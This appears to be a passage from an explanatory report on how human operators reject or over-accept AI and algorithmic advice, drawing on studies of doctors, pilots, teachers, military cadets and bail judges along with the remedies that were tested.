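Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. The researchers found the same preference when participants predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. When other researchers were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected the opposite.

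People with this preference can still use an algorithm too little. The estimate of 163 pounds was the average of 415 guesses, so it should have been much more reliable than one person's guess, and even a weight of 0.45 was probably too low.

Four differences help reconcile these results with algorithm aversion. The most important is whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the weight experiment had not, and Logg and colleagues note that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than the human. However, in an earlier study by Dijkstra, people continued to favour a computer's advice even after seeing it err.

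Some apparent distrust of algorithms is excessive trust in one's own judgment. In an experiment with 403 people, the preference for an algorithm over another person's estimate weakened when participants had to give up their own estimate to use the algorithm. People also discount advice from other people. They typically move 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, when moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

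Expertise can make people less receptive to algorithmic advice. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The type of task also matters, though perhaps less than expected. In earlier studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, but Logg and colleagues found that people favoured the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction.

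### Doctors and an unfamiliar test

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes an experiment that separated distrust of AI from doubts about its accuracy. In it, 372 Danish family doctors read descriptions of imaginary patients with a possible urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, and revised their estimates after receiving a test result. Some were told that the result came from a urine dipstick, which they used routinely, and others that it came from an AI tool with the same stated accuracy.

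Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. Those who ignored it worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing and quality of care were similar. Many doctors said they did not understand how the tool turned data into a prediction.

The doctors were especially reluctant to trust negative results from the AI. The part of the dipstick test used in the experiment is better at ruling out infection than confirming it. According to figures that Huang and colleagues cite, it detects 81% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 58% of patients without one. If the initial chance of infection is 50%, a positive result should raise it to about 66%, and a negative result should lower it to about 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They reacted too weakly to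 negative AI results and were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after them than after negative dipsticks.

This was a bias in the experiment, because equally accurate results should get equal weight. Some extra caution would be reasonable in a real clinic. A doctor has seen how dipsticks fail but may have only a developer's figures for a new AI, and those figures may come from patients unlike the doctor's own.

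### When false alarms justify rejection

Operators may also reject correct warnings because they have received so many false ones. Suppose that one prescription in 200 would cause harm, and software flags 90% of the harmful prescriptions and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 prescriptions, the software gives 45 correct warnings and about 498 false ones, so 92% of its warnings are false. A doctor who overrides nine in ten of these warnings could therefore be making good decisions.

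Such a high override rate could also come from alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. In the two studies of prescribing alerts described earlier, reviewers judged whether each override in a sample was appropriate. If those samples were typical, the results imply roughly the following for every 100 warnings.

| Outcome per 100 warnings | Drug interactions | Drugs and the kidneys |
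|---|---|---|
| Prescriber accepted the warning | 40 | 22 |
| Prescriber overrode it appropriately | 41 | 23 |
| Prescriber overrode it inappropriately | 19 | 55 |

For drug interactions, the high override rate was largely a sound response to a poor system. Prescribers who obeyed every warning would have made at least 41 unnecessary changes per 100 warnings. The kidney warnings were more often worth following, yet prescribers overrode more of them. They may have learned to dismiss warnings in general because of false alarms from other parts of the software, but the override figures alone are not enough to establish that.

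Even a system that is usually wrong may deserve attention. If ignoring a real warning is 20 times as bad as changing a prescription unnecessarily, the override threshold is a 20/21 chance, or about 95%, that the warning is false. In the example above, 92% of warnings are false, so dismissing them all unread would do more harm than obeying them all. Checking each one would be better still if it took little time. If 97% were false, dismissing them all unread would do less harm than obeying them all, and the remedy would be to fix the software.

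Overriding can also prevent operators from discovering that a system is good. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns whether an AI was right only after taking a biopsy. If the AI recommends a biopsy and the doctor declines, the doctor doesn't find out who was right. A perfectly rational doctor who starts out doubtful may therefore never learn how accurate the AI is, and may keep overriding some of its recommendations indefinitely.

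### The same advice from an AI or a person

Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be disastrous. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

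Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets did not follow correct advice in 44.4% of responses and the public in 45.1%, which Kahn and colleagues classified as algorithm aversion. Cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The researchers conclude that military training may protect against automation bias without making people more willing to accept good advice.

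The aversion figures are probably much too high. The study counted participants as following the AI only if they switched to its answer, and it seems to have included rounds in which their first answer already matched the AI's. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice. That gives roughly 520 rounds with advice, close to the 516 used to calculate the cadets' percentages. If so, a cadet who identified a plane correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would have counted as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their measure to distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

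Cadets were about as likely to change their answer for an AI as for a human analyst, but they switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Neither difference had much effect on the public's answers.

In another experiment, an AI label made experts less likely to correct a mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A list showed which answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI had.

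When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average. Labelling the mark as coming from an AI widened that gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. Many who voiced reservations worried that it would ignore a student's circumstances. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, but this explanation is uncertain because teachers rated the AI's ability below a human grader's even when the mark was harsh. The experiment does show that people can express distrust of AI in a survey and still leave its errors uncorrected.

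### Telling a biased rejection from a justified one

A rejection is biased if it depends on something that has no bearing on whether the recommendation is right. One test is to change the stated source of the advice while keeping the advice and its known accuracy the same, as in the Danish experiment. If people then respond differently, at least one of the responses is wrong. But when the operator doesn't know how accurate the adviser is, the source may be useful evidence.

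An AI's error can be good or bad grounds for distrust, depending on how much the operator already knows about the system. If a system has made 50 errors in 1,000 comparable cases, one more raises its observed error rate only from 5% to 5.1%. An error is much more informative if it occurs in the first few cases of a new system or reveals a recurring fault, such as a failure to read scans from one type of machine. Even then, the operator should compare the AI's errors with their own on similar cases.

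Overrides may instead expose a flaw in what the system was designed to do. At the online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm that recommended box sizes did not account for items that fold or compress. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that warehouse workers sometimes packed orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. In a study of the warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to override. Workers then overrode the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

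Other workers chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended, possibly because larger boxes were easier to pack. That may have been sensible for a worker trying to save effort, but it cost the company money. The worker's goal differed from the algorithm's objective, so the override was neither aversion to algorithms nor a correction of an error. Showing the worker that the algorithm was accurate would not have resolved the disagreement.

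### Which findings apply to current AI

Operators probably still tend to trust themselves too much, since this tendency does not depend on how the AI works. The Danish doctors' responses in 2026 and the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues both fit this pattern. The evidence for a general dislike of advice from machines is weaker. The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI in one situation, and the cadets treated AI and human advisers much alike.

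The evidence on how people react to errors is harder to apply to newer AI systems. The 2015 experiments used fixed statistical models, which participants reasonably thought could not learn from mistakes. People may be more forgiving of a system that can explain its answers or adjust when corrected, or less forgiving when a fluent answer turns out to be false.

Dietvorst and colleagues also did not know whether people would abandon an algorithm many times more accurate than themselves. They considered the question less urgent because algorithms rarely had so large an advantage in practice. That is no longer a safe assumption. In the trial of written medical cases described earlier, GPT-4's shortfall from a perfect score was less than a third of the doctors'. Abandoning such a system after one mistake would sacrifice more accuracy than it did in most of the original experiments.

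Better AI should reduce false alarms, for example by checking whether a doctor has already dealt with a risk. But if harm is rare, many false alarms will remain even after a large improvement. In the earlier prescribing example, cutting the rate of false alarms on harmless prescriptions from 5% to 1% would still leave about 69% of warnings false. Doctors would be right to override most warnings, provided they could tell which were false.

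## Why operators accept bad recommendations

Operators also accept bad advice that they could have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence, and omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Authority to override does little to prevent omission errors, because there is no recommendation to reject and nothing prompts the operator to look for a problem.

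### Both errors in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer's recommendations. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 80 participants, all students, tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. For half of them, a computer monitored the instruments, announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

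The session included 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the computer | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the computer was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (inferred from the total) |
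| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

The students with the computer still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the computer failed. At those rates, the computer would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five, instead of one in eight. This estimate is rough, partly because the researchers counted students as noticing an unannounced event if they responded at all, even by pressing the wrong button.

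The students used the computer as a substitute for the gauges, but not because they overestimated its reliability. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

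### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort and most checks find nothing, so an operator who skips them will nearly always get away with it. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with an AI that errs on one scan in 100. Checking every answer would turn up an error about every two days. If the AI erred on one scan in 10,000, it would take about 200 working days. Skipping the checks is the right decision when the expected harm is too small to justify the effort. It becomes a bias when the evidence is in plain view and takes almost no effort to consult, such as a reading on a nearby gauge.

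*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors find growths and tumours but has not helped them reason through complex cases. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

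People who rely on a system to flag problems can also become less watchful where it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Such misses would be rarer in ordinary screening, which might make readers even less watchful.

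Anchoring happens when the first answer people see influences their own judgement. A doctor who reads an AI's "abnormal" result before listening to a heart may listen for an abnormality and notice the sounds that fit, so the result influences the doctor's judgement before it is fully formed.

The last cause is self-doubt. Aviation Today points out that a pilot who sees a conflict between computer and instruments may assume that he has fallen behind events rather than that the hardware has failed. Radiology residents gave similar reasons in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, which asked why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's assessment. Some said they had overlooked something the AI flagged, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were,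 the main reason was trust in the AI.

The causes call for different remedies. Asking doctors to judge a case before they see the AI's answer should weaken anchoring, but it will not help a doctor who reaches the right answer and then gives it up for the AI's.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

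| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

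The study compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had incorrect ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 with incorrect suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only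 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't influence experts, and the mammography study suggests they do.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study, of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but those from models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could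 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

If a biased model supplied more than about a fifth of the predictions and the standard model supplied the rest, the AI would lower clinicians' overall accuracy. Below that level, clinicians would still do better with the AI than without it, even if they sometimes accepted bad advice. The flight experiment gave a similar figure, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

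Doctors seem to catch more errors in some routine work. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. They presumably corrected the rest, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

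Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the trial and one of the errors planted in it. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and a blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen.

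Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians given the planted errors averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

The difference of 11.6 points probably understates the effect of reading a planted error, because some physicians did not consult the AI at all and only three cases contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those cases, the average drop there was about 23 points. But the difference also includes whatever the other group gained from good advice, and the trial had no group without AI access that would separate the two effects. The flawed advice may have made physicians do worse than they would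 have alone, or it may only have deprived them of help. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors who follow a bad recommendation may never see evidence that it was bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that evidence in an experiment with 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

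| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness as rated for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness as rated for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
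| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the physicians not only believed the labels but also thought that a useless drug worked.

The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of the others would have recovered, only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, so they saw few of the cases that would have shown them that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Hogarth's typhoid doctor also made his own mistaken belief look right, but these physicians got theirs from an AI.

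In the first experiment, physicians who thought well of AI in general, or who rated this one as reliable, did not follow the labels significantly more than the others did. Like the students who underrated their computer, these physicians showed that people's reported trust is a poor guide to whether they will catch an error.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence justifies their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

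### An AI that gradually failed

An AI can also start out reliable and go wrong later, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers had set the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the on-screen display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

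Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. They did worse than the AI on the first ten, when it was right 90% of the time. After that they did better than the AI, but worse than the second group's initial judgements. Their overrides therefore lowered accuracy while the AI was good and raised it once the AI was bad. Few participants noticed the AI's decline, and only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

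The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, so participants' final accuracy on them equals the share of its answers they rejected. They rejected 58%, compared with the 50% they would have been expected to reject by tossing a coin.

Cognitive forcing, which required participants to judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. On the last ten sounds, these participants gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial judgements had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but they often abandoned right answers. Every time one of them switched to the AI's answer in the last block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

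Anchoring cannot explain that, since the participants had already committed to their initial judgements. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their initial judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those judgements did not become less accurate. When someone's judgements keep differing from those of a system with a stated accuracy of 96%, it is natural for them to conclude that they are the one making mistakes.

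They could have noticed the AI getting worse by counting how often they disagreed with it. Suppose that, working alone, someone judges 80% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate on about 26% of sounds. If its accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on 44%, and if it is always wrong, on 80%. An operator can see that rise without knowing any of the right answers. They can't tell from the count whether their own judgement or the AI's has deteriorated, but testing both on a few recordings with known diagnoses would show which.

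Only 11 of the 48 participants described as "physicians" in the experiment were experienced physicians; 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect the results, but with so few experienced participants they could have missed a difference. The AI also failed much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order. Tiredness might have contributed to the decline, although the accuracy of the initial judgements stayed steady, which makes this less likely.

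In a hospital, a single doctor may be unable to tell that an AI system is failing. Sánchez describes how hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so only someone who collected them could see the pattern. This is why Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share the monitoring.

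### Would a person's bad advice do the same harm?

Wrong advice might mislead doctors no matter who gives it, in which case these experiments reveal little about AI in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment that gives this objection some support. Doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Schlicker and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same wrong answers from a colleague, so they could not measure how much of the damage was specific to AI. The Greek teachers deferred somewhat more to an AI than to a colleague, but only over harsh marks.

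If the objection is right, the harm to the patient is the same, but some remedies look less promising. Warning doctors about AI in particular, for example, would not fix a general habit of accepting advice without weighing it. The objection applies less well to omission errors than to commission errors. The students in the flight experiment received no false information about the events they missed. They stopped looking for those events because they were relying on the automated aid to detect them.

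A flawed AI model can also spread an error further than a badly informed consultant advising colleagues, because the model can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it.

### Which remedies work

Skitka also tested several safeguards on 144 students doing the same flight task, either alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they must. A third group learned that they must check, that people tend to over-rely on such systems, and how the two kinds of error arise. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Only teaching students about the bias made a clear difference, and those students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

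None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member. That last result is discouraging for organisations that rely on a second person to catch errors, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to work on.

Part of the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reported that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. Its failure in the heart-sound experiment doesn't contradict that finding, because the technique can work only if people keep to their first judgement when the AI disagrees. It may help people who would otherwise not have thought about the case, but fail with those who have thought about it and then lose confidence in their judgement.

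Another trial found little difference between the two orders. As Bihorac reports, Everett and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through written cases, with either the AI or the physician giving the first opinion. Average reasoning scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did seem to affect the AI. In 58 exchanges the researchers examined, the AI listed the same three diagnoses as the physician 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's list, but only 3% of the time when it went first. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a judgement without showing it to the AI.

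Explanations have done little to stop people from accepting wrong advice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the map sometimes highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

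In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, participants accepted fewer of the AI's errors when they saw similar examples than when they saw feature weights. A heatmap is more like the feature weights. To catch an error with one, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and infer that the prediction is unsound. A similar case that the AI got wrong is direct evidence that it may be wrong again. A doctor deciding whether to override probably benefits more from seeing the AI's record on similar cases than from an explanation of its reasoning.

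### What accepted errors reveal about overrides

The mammography results suggest that most of the radiologists should not have overridden more often, although these studies may seem to favor more overrides. Radiologists overrode good advice when they rated a mammogram wrongly after a correct suggestion, and bad advice when they rated it correctly after a wrong one. We can therefore work out from the published percentages how much the overrides helped on the 40 test mammograms, assuming that the percentages for correct suggestions apply to the 28 correct suggestions in that set.

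| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Ratio | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40, or 70%. At that error rate, overrides improve accuracy only if the ratio is above about 2.3. The inexperienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but they would still have done better to accept every suggestion, because they were as likely to reject a right one as to correct a wrong one. Only the very experienced group gained from overriding, and it had just five members. The same person can therefore show automation bias and override poorly, and both come from being unable to tell when the AI is wrong.

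Some operators can tell when a recommendation is wrong and still accept it, so their overrides reflect only part of what they know. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an operator has a hunch against it in 60 of those and in 90 of the 900 cases where it is right. The hunches have a likelihood ratio of 6, below the 9 needed to justify acting on all of them if overriding a correct recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one. The quality of the actual overrides depends on which hunches the operator suppresses.

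| Hunches the operator acts on | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Likelihood ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 | 90 | 6 | −3 points |
| A random half | 30 | 45 | 6 | −1.5 points |
| The strongest, if these are more accurate | 30 | 15 | 18 | +1.5 points |

In the last row, operators' reluctance to override filters out weaker hunches, so the overrides that remain deserve more trust than their hunches in general. But this requires operators to feel surer when they are more likely to be right, and the heart-sound experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. Participants grew less confident while their initial judgements stayed just as accurate, so something other than accuracy was lowering their confidence, perhaps the AI's disagreement. Operators like that will suppress good hunches along with bad ones, so the fact that they acted on a hunch is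 little evidence that it was right.

An operator who accepts a recommendation may have checked it and agreed, failed to check it, or had a correct objection and dropped it. Schlicker and colleagues could identify the dropped objections only because half their participants had recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. If operators record nothing before they see the recommendation, no one can tell from a low override rate whether they have no useful hunches or have learned to ignore them.

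## What judges' overrides of bail recommendations show

Most experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice use invented cases or practice material. American bail courts have years of real cases in which judges jailed or released people against a recommendation. Court records rarely show whether a judge acted on a hunch or for a reason the judge could have stated, so studies of these overrides cover both.

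### The bail decision and its missing outcomes

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. The judge may accept a promise to return, require check-ins or drug treatment, demand money, or order detention. These hearings take place within days of the arrest and last two to five minutes, as Esthappan notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

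Many courts give the judge a risk score, which adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. To turn the score into a recommendation, someone has to choose the score at which the advice changes from "release" to "detain", and that choice depends on how bad needless detention is compared with a new crime.

When a judge releases someone the algorithm would detain, the court can see how that person behaved after release, but when a judge detains someone the algorithm would release, nobody learns what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also makes the algorithm hard to evaluate, because judges detained some of the people it would have released, and the ones they did release may have been safer.

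### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this, in work that the Review of Economic Studies later published. Judges who release fewer people can have less misconduct simply because they are stricter. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. The method has four steps:

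1. Use the rota. Judges in the city they studied work rotating shifts, so it is close to chance which judge gets a given case. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants.
2. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and look only at defendants at or below it. Some judges release nearly all of them, and those judges' cases show how the whole group behaves when free. If no judge releases everyone, draw a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
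3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to cover the range of judges' release rates.
4. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, then estimate how many judges are truly better or worse, allowing for luck.

Suppose four judges each get 1,000 defendants with the same mix of risks. In each group, the algorithm gives 800 defendants a low score and recommends release, and gives the other 200 a high score and recommends detention.

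| Who decides | Low-score defendants released | Misconduct among them | High-score defendants released | Misconduct among them | Misconduct rate, all released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 800 | 96 | 200 | 60 | 15.6% |
| Algorithm | 800 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Judge B | 700 | 66 | 100 | 14 | 10% |
| Judge C | 700 | 82 | 100 | 30 | 14% |
| Judge D | 700 | 94 | 100 | 42 | 17% |

Because Judge A releases everyone, we know that 96 of the 800 low-score defendants get into trouble when free. These are the 800 the algorithm would release, so its row in the table uses that figure, although it never decided a case. Each of the other three judges also releases 800 people but overrides 200 of the algorithm's recommendations.

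Only 66 of the low-score defendants whom Judge B released got into trouble, so the 100 whom B detained must have included about 30 of the 96 who would have done so if released. B also released 14 high-score defendants who got into trouble, so B's overrides reduced misconduct overall. Judge D's overrides detained about 2 defendants who would have gotten into trouble and released 42 who did. D did worse than a lottery releasing 80% of defendants, which would give a misconduct rate of 15.6%. All three judges have the same override rate.

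### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations, 12% of the recommendations to release, and 18% of all recommendations.

An estimated 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, and about 69% did worse than random selection. The first estimate is fairly firm, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 100%. The second is much less precise, at roughly 42% to 97%, so it is less certain that most judges did worse than chance.

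On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested again. Releasing all 100 would have raised that number to about 15 and kept 17 more people out of jail.

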